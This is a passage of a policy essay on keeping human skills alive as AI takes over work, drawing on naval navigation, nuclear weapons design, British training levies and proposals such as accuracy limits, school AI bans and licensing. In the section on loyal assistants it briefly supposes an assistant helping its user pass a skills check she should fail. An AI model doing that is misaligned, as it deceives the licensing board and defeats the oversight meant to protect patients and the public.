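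The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation in stages. The Los Angeles Times dates the end of the Naval Academy's full course to 1998 and the end of all training in the fleet to 2006. *Charting a New Course*, by Navy press officer Arneson (2015), says the Academy removed the subject in 2006. Both Academy dates may be right if a few lessons continued after the full course ended. The Navy brought training back for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015, because it had no backup if GPS failed. Press reports stressed cyberattacks, but Arneson considers ordinary electrical faults and satellite malfunctions more likely.

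The Academy restored very little of its celestial navigation training. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, reported that students got three hours of theory within a broader course and did not learn to use a sextant. Officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare School had 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice.

Three hours would be too little if every officer needed the skill, but a ship needs only a few people who can find its position without GPS. This is the situation with fifty keepers from the first section, where each person would rather leave the job to someone else. The Navy avoids that problem because it picks the keepers, trains them during working hours and pays their salaries.

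It was also easy to start teaching celestial navigation again. Most of the subject is in textbooks, so a good student can learn it from a book and a sextant. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching it. One of its instructors gave the Naval Academy his materials, the Los Angeles Times reported. Merchant officers need the skill for their certificates under the international convention on seafarers' training.

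There is less evidence on whether the restored training works. Students take tests on the theory, and the Academy's sailing team has navigated by the stars in a race to Bermuda, switching GPS off 50 miles from the coast. The race tested the skill in practice, but with only one keen crew. The Navy could find out more by switching off GPS on a sample of ships without warning and comparing the positions the navigators calculate with the ships' actual positions.

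### Designing nuclear weapons without testing them

Celestial navigation survived a gap partly because people had written it down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design cannot be fully preserved in writing. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and concluded that much of the designers' knowledge was tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work alongside others and cannot fully put it into words.

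Computer programs predicted explosions only approximately, so designers had to judge how far to trust each prediction. They had learned this by comparing their predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the designers retired without successors, the weapons would in a sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to redo much of the development, even with the documents.

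They also pointed to how slowly the bomb spread. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American design from spies in 1945 but didn't test a copy until 1949. This is weaker evidence than the interviews, because the Soviet Union first had to build reactors to make plutonium, which would have taken years no matter how well its scientists understood the design.

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. In the following years Congress and the Department of Energy set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which replaced tests with computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and inspection of stored weapons. It costs taxpayers billions of dollars a year. The weapons laboratories employ weapon designers, so a young physicist can build a career on a skill that no one else pays for. Every year the laboratories' directors report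 on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing.

That yearly report is also the main evidence that the skill has survived, so the check is slightly circular. The directors rely on their designers' judgement, and fewer and fewer designers have seen a test. Someone who was 30 at the last one is now 64. If the younger staff had lost the ability to spot a flaw, they might not realize it. Meng's point about a society's capacity to verify AI output applies here to a few hundred specialists.

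### Two losses and what they cost

The same weapons programme lost the skill of making Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government discovered this in the 2000s, when it wanted to refurbish the warheads. The US Government Accountability Office explained in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the programme had kept few records of the process, and that nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the skill cost about $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

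Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained why the product was faulty even though the engineers had rebuilt the old process. The original raw material contained an impurity that the process needed, and modern cleaning removed it. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so keeping them on the payroll or interviewing them better before they retired would not have been enough. Only continued production, or luck, would have kept the impurity in the process.

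Britain's loss was larger. When the Ministry of Defence ordered the first Astute-class submarines in 1997, British engineers had not designed a new class for years. In *Learning from Experience* (2011), John Schank and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, describe how designers had left during the gap, while the ministry had cut its own technical staff and given the contractor more responsibility. As a result, neither side could easily see that the project was in trouble. In 2003 the ministry and the contractor renegotiated the contract and brought in engineers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. The first boat entered service in 2010, about five years late, and the first three went more than £1 billion over budget.

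Lost skill caused only part of this cost, because the contract was badly designed and the builders were also adopting new design software. But the total gives an idea of the scale. For comparison, keeping 200 designers at work for ten years at £100,000 a year each would have cost £200 million. These staffing figures are invented but plausible.

Electric Boat could help Britain partly because the American government had ordered extra submarines in the 1990s to keep its shipyards working. Britain turned to a country that had kept the skill, much as the Navy turned to the merchant academy. This is possible only if the skill survives somewhere. If people everywhere gave up a skill in the same decade because the same few AI models did the work, there might be nobody left to teach it.

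### Training that rivals can poach

A navy can train a navigator without worrying that another navy will hire her, unlike most employers, which face the risk of poaching described in the last section.

In *Human Capital* (1964), Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which helps only the firm that provides it. In a competitive labour market, a worker with general training can get a salary that reflects all of her added value, because rival firms will bid for her. The firm that trained her gains nothing, so it won't pay for the training, but she has reason to pay for it herself, usually by accepting low wages while she learns. On this account, poaching does no harm as long as beginners can afford to work for those wages.

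The junior engineer from the last section cost her firm 50 to train and was then worth 60 more than her salary. In Becker's market, her salary would rise to close that gap. She would pay the 50 herself by accepting a lower wage during training, and earn 60 more afterwards. But many 22-year-olds can't live on a wage reduced by that much, and banks rarely lend against future skill.

Some firms do pay for general training. German companies have long spent more on many of their apprentices than the apprentices produced. Daron Acemoglu, who later co-wrote the model of knowledge collapse, and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained this in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998) and *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999). When training raises productivity more than wages, the employer keeps part of the gain. Wages can lag because a union sets the scale, because changing jobs is hard or,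 in the 1998 paper, because a worker's present employer knows how good she is and other firms don't.

The model in that paper can have two equilibria. If few trained workers leave their firms, other firms suspect that those who do are the ones their employers were happy to lose, and therefore offer low wages. Good workers then stay, which makes training profitable. If many leave, they include plenty of good workers, so outside offers are higher, more workers leave, and firms train little. Acemoglu and Pischke tested this on German apprentices who had left their firms for military service. Other employers had no reason to think badly of these apprentices, who did earn more than those who had stayed.

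In the engineer's case, the firm keeps all 60 as long as she stays. If fewer than one in six juniors left, instead of half, the firm could expect to get back more than the 50 it spent, and would keep training without help. So employers with low turnover may keep training beginners for some time after those with high turnover stop.

### Two British levies

A government can also make every firm contribute. In the example, half of all juniors leave, and a grant of 20 for each junior would be enough to make training worthwhile again. A levy on all the firms in the industry could pay for the grant, an approach Britain has tried twice.

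Under Britain's Industrial Training Act of 1964, more than two dozen industry boards collected a percentage of payroll and paid grants to firms that trained workers. In engineering the levy started at 2.5 percent. Employers complained about paperwork and about grants for training that firms would have done anyway. A 1973 act capped most levies at 1 percent and let firms that trained enough apply for an exemption. In the early 1980s the government abolished most of the boards. The board for construction, where workers often change employers, still collects its levy.

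Manufacturers had roughly 240,000 apprentices in the mid-1960s and little more than 50,000 by 1990. Manufacturing employment fell by less than half over those years, so apprentices also became a smaller share of the workforce. Much of the drop in apprentice numbers came after the boards had lost their powers. The levy didn't secure apprenticeship permanently, but it may have slowed the decline while it lasted.

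The Apprenticeship Levy of 2017 takes 0.5 percent of payroll from employers whose payroll is above £3 million. In England they can spend the money only on apprenticeships, and they lose any they don't spend in time.

| Apprenticeships started in England | 2016/17 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 495,000 | 337,000 |
| By people under 19 | 123,000 | 78,000 |
| At the higher levels (4 and above) | 37,000 | 113,000 |

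The total fell by about a third, while higher-level apprenticeships tripled. Other reforms, including stricter requirements for training away from the job, came in at about the same time, and the pandemic followed, so the levy is not the only possible cause. But we would expect a shift towards higher levels when firms choose how to spend money they would otherwise lose. An experienced manager is less likely to leave than a school-leaver, so a firm gains more by training the manager. The levy raised money for training but largely failed to solve the original problem, that nobody gains enough from training beginners.

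### What volunteers keep alive

Amateur radio is a well-known example of a skill that people maintain without an employer. In the United States, roughly three-quarters of a million people hold a licence to build and operate their own transmitters. They buy the equipment themselves, practise in the evenings and sometimes carry messages when a storm knocks out the telephone network. Under federal rules, one purpose of the service is to expand the country's supply of "trained operators, technicians, and electronics experts".

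The state gives amateurs reserved radio frequencies that commercial users would otherwise want, and it requires an examination for a licence. But it doesn't make anyone practise, and a licence holder can renew without another test. The clearest example is Morse code, which the regulator dropped from the examination in 2007 and amateurs went on using because they liked it. Their enjoyment is the kind of private value that Andreoni described people getting from giving.

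How well hobbyists can preserve a skill for everyone else depends on how many of them there are. The three-quarters of a million amateur radio licence holders are about 2 in every 1,000 Americans. That proportion might be plenty for emergency messages but far too small if a town needed fifty people to run its waterworks. Hobbyists also choose skills they enjoy, and few people would practise auditing pension funds in their spare time.

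Volunteer groups that preserve a skill can also die out with their members. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep celestial navigation alive, and at its peak it had more than 500 members. It disbanded in 2002, nine years before the Navy resumed teaching the skill to its navigators. "The old celestial navigators all passed away", Carraway told the Los Angeles Times. Unlike amateur radio, the foundation had no licence or reserved frequency to offer newcomers, and most of its members had presumably learned the skill when their work required it.

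### Does it take an authority?

One explanation for the successes is that each time a single body could command, license or tax the people concerned, but the cases only partly support this.

| Skill | Who gained | Who paid | Who enforced practice | How anyone knew it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | Passengers and airlines | Airlines | The FAA, for listed manoeuvres | Simulator sessions |
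| Celestial navigation | Ships' crews and the country | The Navy | The Navy, by order | Classroom tests, one sailing race |
| Nuclear weapons design | The country, if deterrence works | Taxpayers | The laboratories, as employers | Simulation and the directors' yearly judgement |
| British submarine design | The Royal Navy | Nobody, during the gap | Nobody | The next submarine came late |
| Amateur radio | Hobbyists, and the public in emergencies | Hobbyists | Nobody | An entry examination, and contact with other stations |

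Having a central authority was not enough to preserve skills. The Ministry of Defence was the only customer for British submarines and could have paid designers to keep working. The American government kept its weapons designers through one programme but lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank in another. The levies had the force of law, but apprenticeship still declined. In the Navy, the authority itself caused the loss by ending celestial training throughout the fleet in a single decision, whereas captains deciding separately would probably not all have given it up in the same year.

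An authority was not always necessary, as Morse code shows. In the better cases, somebody with the means to act would suffer from the loss of the skill and could see it coming. The Navy saw that its ships had no backup, and the laboratories knew that testing had ended and that their designers were ageing. With Fogbank, nobody was watching for the loss until the government needed the material again.

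These are also cases that people remember. Historians are unlikely to have written about a skill that disappeared without consequences, or with consequences that nobody traced back to its loss. A list of famous recoveries therefore probably overstates both the usual danger of losing a skill and the usual ability to recover it.

### From a cockpit to a whole population

Every skill that an authority preserved belonged to a small group of employees. The FAA auditors drew their nine airlines from a list of 81. Each airline knows who its pilots are, can order them into a simulator and can ground those who fail. Nobody can do the same with everyone who can weigh evidence or write a clear argument.

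Practice could also take far more time than testing. If a country of 50 million adults tested each of them on one skill for two hours every two years, the tests would take 50 million hours a year, or about 30,000 people's full working time, which a rich country could manage. But if people needed an hour of practice a week to keep that one skill, the practice would take 2.6 billion hours a year, or the full working time of about 1.5 million people.

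These cases apply best to skills for which a society needs only a reserve of trained people, such as running a power grid by hand. The Navy's method works there because an employer can choose who keeps the skill, train them and test them. The cases apply much less well to skills whose value depends on most people having them.

For skills like arithmetic, the closest thing to an authority is compulsory schooling, which requires children's time, uses tax money and tests the results. Schools went on teaching arithmetic after calculators became cheap, and in 2014 England removed calculators from the national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds. But unlike airline pilots, who return to the simulator throughout their careers, most people never take another arithmetic test after they leave school.

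## Rules and funding that could maintain expertise

In the example of 1,000 people, each person gains 5.95 by dropping the skill, but if everyone drops it, each is 44 worse off. A rule or payment can prevent this by offsetting that gain, either by making AI less useful to people who drop the skill or by making the skill worth more to people who keep it. The proposals differ in who would enforce them and how much of AI's benefit people would give up.

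### A limit on the accuracy of AI advice

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator limit the accuracy of the personal advice that AI gives. As the earlier table showed, the payoff in their model peaks at a moderate accuracy. The limit belongs at that peak, where the gain from slightly better advice equals the loss from having less shared knowledge. (The effort people save by learning less hardly matters, because a small change from the effort that suits them best costs or gains them almost nothing.)

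The regulator in the model can't improve the advice, but it can add random errors to it. If the AI's own accuracy is A and the added error has variance V, the accuracy that reaches the user is

1 / (1/A + V)

Lowering an AI's accuracy from 8 to 1.5 requires a V of about 0.54, which means a typical added error of about 0.74. That is large in a model where a guess counts as right only if it is within 1.

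If effort is elastic enough for knowledge to collapse, a society that has already fallen below the tipping point will keep losing knowledge even with the limit in place. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose temporarily stopping AI from giving personal advice, then imposing a permanent limit once knowledge has recovered. They prove that no other policy that eventually settles on a constant limit has a better long-run result.

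The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes this two-phase policy as necessary "in general" in its plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). The proof covers fewer cases, because the halt is unnecessary if knowledge is still above the tipping point and fails if knowledge has sunk below the tipping point that exists even without AI.

The proof also averages payoffs over an endless future, so the payoffs of people who live through the halt don't affect the result. The table applies the paper's equations to the earlier illustration, in a society where AI with an accuracy of 8 has already reduced shared knowledge to 0.07. The elasticity in that illustration is 1, so a limit without a halt would eventually work too.

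| Payoff per person | First period | Second period | Third period | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Limit of 1.5 at once | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Halt for two periods, then a limit of 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The halt rebuilds knowledge faster, but the first group loses more than two-fifths of their payoff. A limit imposed before the decline would also leave the first users worse off. If the same AI arrived while shared knowledge was still at 1, their payoff would be 0.58 with a limit instead of 0.68 without one. People in the model live for one period, so whoever is alive when the rule begins would vote against it. Real people would live to see some of the recovery if a period lasts a few years, but not if it lasts a working lifetime.

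Deliberately making advice worse is also hard in practice. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no developer gains from degrading its own product, accuracy has too many dimensions for a law to specify easily, and states leading in AI have little interest in a treaty that caps accuracy. They consider limits more feasible within single sectors, where some professions already restrict the form advice may take, and they suggest usage warnings like those on medicines as a milder measure.

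Adding noise also raises an ethical problem, because a hospital could hardly defend giving a patient a wrong diagnosis that a regulator's noise had caused. If users knew about the noise, many would switch to an AI system without it, including those that anyone can download and run. A more acceptable rule would limit the kind of help AI gives instead of its accuracy. An assistant could explain how a disease works and leave the diagnosis to the doctor, as the tutor in the Turkish trial gave hints and withheld solutions. This fits the model, in which only personal advice displaces learning, but the line between explaining and advising is hard to draw in conversation.

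In the example of 1,000 people, the limit would have to cut what AI supplies from 8 to about 2. If every keeper adds the same benefit, the limit loses no benefit in the end, because a keeper has 12 with or without AI. If fifty keepers are enough, everyone ends up with 52, below the possible average of 57.70.

### Shared limits on AI in schools

School systems have already adopted rules of this kind. In September 2026, New York City imposed a one-year pause on student use of AI through eighth grade, when pupils are about 13. The pause covers about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils (Gould, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026). High-school students may use AI in limited ways, for subjects such as "AI literacy". Children with disabilities and those learning English keep their assistive technology. Teachers may use AI for some tasks but not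 for grading (Haag, *AI largely to be banned in NYC elementary and middle schools*).

According to New Vision's *New York bans AI use for students until high school* (2026), the city's stated aims concern the children's own education and mental health. But the rule also changes the situation seen in the experiments with parents, where families bought AI partly because other families did. A pupil who does her own work in class no longer competes with classmates who use AI. The rule is easy to enforce in class because teachers can see what the children are doing.

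Teachers can't see what students do at home, and the losses in the Chinese schools mentioned earlier came from homework, so the rule will protect practice only if schools move most of the work that counts into the classroom. The city's ban also covers tutors like the one in the Turkish trial, so students lose some help that is probably harmless. A rule that allowed good tutors and banned tools that just give answers would preserve more of that help, but someone would have to decide which products to allow.

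Norway restricted AI in primary schools three months before New York did, and Stan, in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (2026), counts two such bans in Europe. The European Union's AI Act does not cover pupils' own use of AI. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. Consent may protect a child from an unsuitable product, but it can't solve a collective action problem, because each family still chooses for itself and other families' choices still distort its decision.

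The rule's effects have not been measured yet. Bonk (2026), in *NYC bans the use of generative AI tools in public schools*, reports that the city will study them during the year. This will be difficult because the rule applies to all the younger pupils at once and other school districts differ in many ways. The city could learn more by lifting the pause in randomly chosen schools first. Even then, one year of test scores would show the effect on the pupils but would be weak evidence about the shared stock of competence, which depends on what they can do as adults.

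### Unaided practice as a condition of a licence

A licensing board could maintain expertise by renewing licences only for people who can work without AI. A professional licence is worth a great deal to its holder, so this rule creates a strong incentive to keep the skill. Holders keep it if the licence is worth at least 5.95 more than their best alternative. Licensing boards already exist, know their members and can exclude them. Airline pilots work under this kind of rule, as the historical cases showed.

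Medicine has so far produced more warnings than rules about AI eroding doctors' skills. *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, cites research suggesting that overuse of AI can harm clinical skills. Diaz reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (2026) that hospitals have begun to adopt safeguards for doctors' skills and independent judgement. But a hospital that pays for such safeguards, like a firm that trains beginners, risks having other employers poach its staff.

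Some existing rules come close to what a board would need. A radiologist in the United States has to interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years to go on reading them, and a reading counts whether or not software helped. A board could require the radiologist to record her own judgement on some of the 960 before the software shows its result. This would take a little time, and patients would still get the benefit of AI. The American Board of Internal Medicine moved in the opposite direction in 2022, when it introduced an at-home assessment that let doctors consult any reference except another person.

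Colonoscopy is a harder case because the doctor needs the AI's help during the examination. Randomised trials suggest that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so a doctor who worked without it on one day in ten would miss adenomas in about 0.8 more patients per 100. Suppose that this practice preserved the 6 points of unaided detection that the Polish doctors seemed to lose. If that helped only during outages, the AI would have to be unavailable on more than about one day in eight for the practice to prevent more misses than it caused. If the practice also improved detection on days with the AI, a gain of 0.9 points on those days would be enough, but nobody has tested whether it does.

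A licence condition can also preserve a skill that is no longer needed. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because better technology lets them deal with many complications without open surgery.

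His example also supports a temporary rule, in which a board could require a skill for a fixed number of years and then check whether anyone had needed it. During those fifteen to twenty years, some patients presumably still depended on surgeons who had learned the old way. In the same article, Eric Poon of Duke Health says that when AI is unavailable, "everybody is uncomfortable", and that hospitals have to work out which skills to keep. A log of what went wrong during outages would help them decide.

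Most software engineers and financial analysts don't need a licence, so licensing rules would not cover them, although Lovett considers their occupations among the most vulnerable. For these occupations, Lovett suggests tiered voluntary credentials, which would identify people who have shown that they can work without AI but would not stop others from practising. Clients might pay more for someone with a credential, but only for the benefit they receive themselves, so she would not be rewarded for what she contributes to everyone else.

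### Public pay for experts and open knowledge

A government can also pay people to keep a skill. Suppose it pays 5.95 to everyone in the example who keeps the skill and funds this with an equal tax on all 1,000 people. If everyone keeps the skill, each person pays 5.95, receives 5.95 and has 52, the same as before AI. Someone who drops the skill still pays the tax but receives nothing, so she has 52 instead of 57.95. She is no better off than if she had kept it, and a slightly larger payment would make her worse off.

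The payment scheme could cost a lot to run and still be worthwhile. If testing each person's skill cost 1, everyone would have 51, far more than 8. The greater risk is that AI improves. If it supplied 11 instead of 8, the necessary payment would rise to 8.95. A payment fixed by law at 6 would then fail completely in the example, where everyone is alike, and gradually in a society where people differ.

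If fifty keepers are enough, compensating them costs 300 in total, which is a tax of 0.30 a person and leaves everyone with 57.70. A society that wanted spares in case some fell ill could pay 57 keepers with a tax of about 0.34 a person.

Even this small sum may be hard to obtain. Lovett describes a "Human Reserve Paradox" in which organisations need expertise for crises and unusual cases, but its value stays hidden until a crisis comes, and no single organisation has enough reason to pay for it. A finance ministry could easily undervalue expertise in the same way, because fifty people who practise running the waterworks by hand look idle in every year that the software works.

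Lovett's own proposals address the supply of experts. They include training subsidies where AI has taken over beginners' work, and tax credits or matching funds for firms that keep training beginners. Britain's levies showed that such money can end up funding people whom firms would have trained anyway, so a grant should probably depend on hiring beginners.

Governments could also fund the places where people share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi suggest open repositories, professional standards bodies and universities that check and preserve knowledge. They prefer this to limiting AI accuracy because no company has to make its product worse and a country can act without waiting for others. In the knowledge-collapse model, doubling how much of each person's learning reaches the common pool would raise the long-run payoff at an AI accuracy of 4 from 0.39 to 0.47, more than the 0.42 that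 people had before AI.

In the example of 1,000 people, however, pooling alone does almost nothing to preserve the skill. If a repository doubled what each keeper contributes to everyone, from 0.05 to 0.10, the gain from dropping the skill would fall only from 5.95 to 5.90. Everyone would still drop it, leaving nobody to contribute to the repository. The two models differ because people in the knowledge-collapse model keep learning a little for their own benefit. A repository therefore helps in fields where people still have some private reason to learn.

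Kallel and El Louadi also suggest companies could give free access to AI in return for data or corrections. This would reward contributors directly, but the knowledge might end up in the company's model instead of a public archive.

### A common rule among providers

A provider that offered its AI only to people who maintain a skill would lose users to its rivals, as explained in the section on loyal assistants. An agreement among all providers to set the same condition would prevent this.

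During China's university entrance examination in June 2025, several companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, stopped their chatbots from answering questions from photographs. Pupils had little to gain by changing chatbot because all the large ones had done the same. But the restriction covered one function and lasted only for the examination, whereas a rule to preserve skills would have to last for years and allow many legitimate uses of the same function.

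Such an agreement could also break competition law, which exists to stop rivals from jointly offering customers less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The US Supreme Court held that the society could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Providers who agreed to withhold help would be making much the same argument if they defended the agreement by saying that competition was eroding people's skills.

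European law leaves more room for competitors to make agreements that benefit society. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement in which manufacturers of washing machines stopped making the least efficient models, partly because the benefit to society far exceeded the extra cost to buyers. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to society count if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the customers who lose out. In the example, the two groups are the same 1,000 people. For a skill like structural engineering the overlap is smaller, because the customers are engineers and most of the beneficiaries are people who use buildings and bridges.

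It is safer for providers to ask a government to impose the rule, which American law allows competitors to do together. A regulator could then fine providers that broke the rule, and could be held to account for its choice of skills. Providers could still avoid the rule by operating from abroad, and users could avoid it by downloading a model.

People seem open to either government regulation or self-regulation by technology companies when AI is used at work. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Respondents preferred government regulation in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference in the workplace. The proposals concerned AI in general, and respondents might feel differently about a rule that withheld AI's help from them.

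### Self-governance on Ostrom's principles

Some groups look after a shared resource without a government or a market. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight features common to the long-lived arrangements. Lovett proposes that professions experiment with these features. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of what each could mean for a profession.

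| Ostrom's principle | What a profession might do |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Keep a register of members |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | Ask firms that hire more experts to train more beginners |
| Members help to make the rules | Let practitioners decide which tasks to practise without AI |
| Monitoring | Have colleagues watch each other work unaided |
| Graduated sanctions | Warn privately, then publish the lapse, then expel |
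| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Offer a quick appeal to a panel |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Obtain the state's permission to enforce the rules |
| Nesting of local rules in wider ones | Set hospital rules within a national standard |

Lovett describes three levels at which such rules could form. Firms could introduce AI in stages, require beginners to work independently for a minimum period before using it, and reserve some work for practice without it. Professional associations could try different combinations of the eight principles and copy what works. Governments could pay for the experiments and for training. Lovett wants governments to invest before they prohibit anything, and presents all of this as hypotheses to test.

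The firm-level evidence is limited but encouraging. Lovett cites a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors who had to engage actively with an AI's reasoning diagnosed at least as well as before. The trial tested doctors working with AI, so it doesn't show how well they could diagnose without it. In a survey of 860 software developers, respondents resisted using AI for mentoring, which suggests that some teaching will continue without any rule.

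The comparison with irrigation is weakest on monitoring. A farmer can see that her neighbour has opened a sluice gate out of turn, but an engineer's colleagues may not notice for years that she has stopped checking her own calculations. If an association tests a quarter of its members, the penalty for failing must exceed about 24 to outweigh a gain of 5.95. Ostrom found that sanctions usually began much lower and that people complied largely because they saw others complying, which a profession can't rely on if it can't observe compliance.

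The right to organise also has legal limits. In 2015 the United States Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, a body controlled by practising dentists that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. Such a board is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The ruling protects customers from professions that use standards to keep out rivals, as a board could do by declaring that only its members' unaided work was safe. It also means that a profession needs state supervision if it is to govern itself with serious penalties.

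Self-governance therefore suits small groups whose members see each other work, such as the surgeons at one hospital or the crew of eight in the first section. Lovett expects the worst losses in fields such as technology and financial analysis, whose associations are least able to experiment.

### What loyal assistants can do under a rule

Once a rule or a payment makes keeping a skill the better choice for a user, an assistant aligned to her will advise her to keep it, even if it earlier advised her to drop it. It can then help her maintain the skill, which it had no reason to do before.

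Paying volunteers to keep the skill could help. Suppose that fifty keepers are enough, and that keeping the skill costs people a net amount spread evenly between 2 and 10. Each person's assistant tells a public fund the lowest payment she would accept. The fund picks the fifty people with the lowest figures and pays each of them the fifty-first lowest figure, about 2.40, for a total of about 120 instead of 300. A person's own figure affects whether the fund picks her but not what it pays her, so her assistant serves her best by reporting it honestly. Voluntary funds fail because people can decline to contribute, and raising the money through a tax avoids this problem. The scheme would fail if one provider's model answered for most of the 1,000 people and overstated everyone's figure.

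A tutor could make the rule cheaper or unnecessary. Keeping the skill costs 10 over a lifetime. If good tutoring reduced that to 7, the payment needed would fall from 5.95 to 2.95. If it reduced the cost below 4.05, people would keep the skill without payment. No trial has shown a saving that large, and the tutors in the trials taught beginners, while most of the lifetime cost may come from maintaining the skill.

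An assistant that serves only its user is less suited to monitoring whether she still practises her skills. It can see which work she does herself, and if she is practising, she will want it to prove this to the board. If she isn't, it has no reason to report her, and a loyal but unscrupulous assistant might help her pass. The board would do better to rely on an examination in a room without AI, which the assistant could help her prepare for.

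### How many keepers a skill needs

Which policy to choose depends mainly on how many people have to keep the skill. The table compares two payments in both versions of the example, showing what each person ends up with after tax.

| | Every keeper adds the same benefit | Fifty keepers are enough |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8 | 8 |
| Government pays fifty people | 10.20 | 57.70 |
| Government pays everyone | 52 | 52 |

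Paying everyone when fifty would be enough costs each person 5.70, while paying only fifty when everyone is needed costs each person 41.80. A government unsure how many are needed would therefore do better on average by paying everyone if it thought there was more than a 12 percent chance that everyone is needed. This holds only while the public still benefits from people keeping the skill. If AI now provides all of that benefit, paying everyone costs each person 6 and achieves nothing.

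A few experts are probably enough to run a power grid or a waterworks by hand, find a ship's position without satellites, or maintain old software that a bank still depends on. A public body can pay them to keep these skills while everyone else uses AI freely. A limit on AI's accuracy or a common rule among AI providers would be a poor choice here, because it would take AI help away from the many people who don't need to keep these skills.

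Reading, arithmetic, weighing evidence and following an argument are valuable to a society because most people can do them. Jurors, voters and patients can't hand their judgement to a small group of specialists. Lifelong practice would take so much of everyone's time that the practical way to maintain these skills is compulsory schooling, which can limit AI use while students practise and exclude it from examinations.

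A country needs many more than fifty doctors or engineers who can recognise a wrong answer, because each works on different patients or buildings, but probably not all of them need every unaided skill. A licence could require everyone to show that they can catch an AI's mistakes, and public money could pay a smaller number to keep and teach all the unaided skills. In software and finance, no board can impose that requirement, so governments would have to begin by funding the smaller group.
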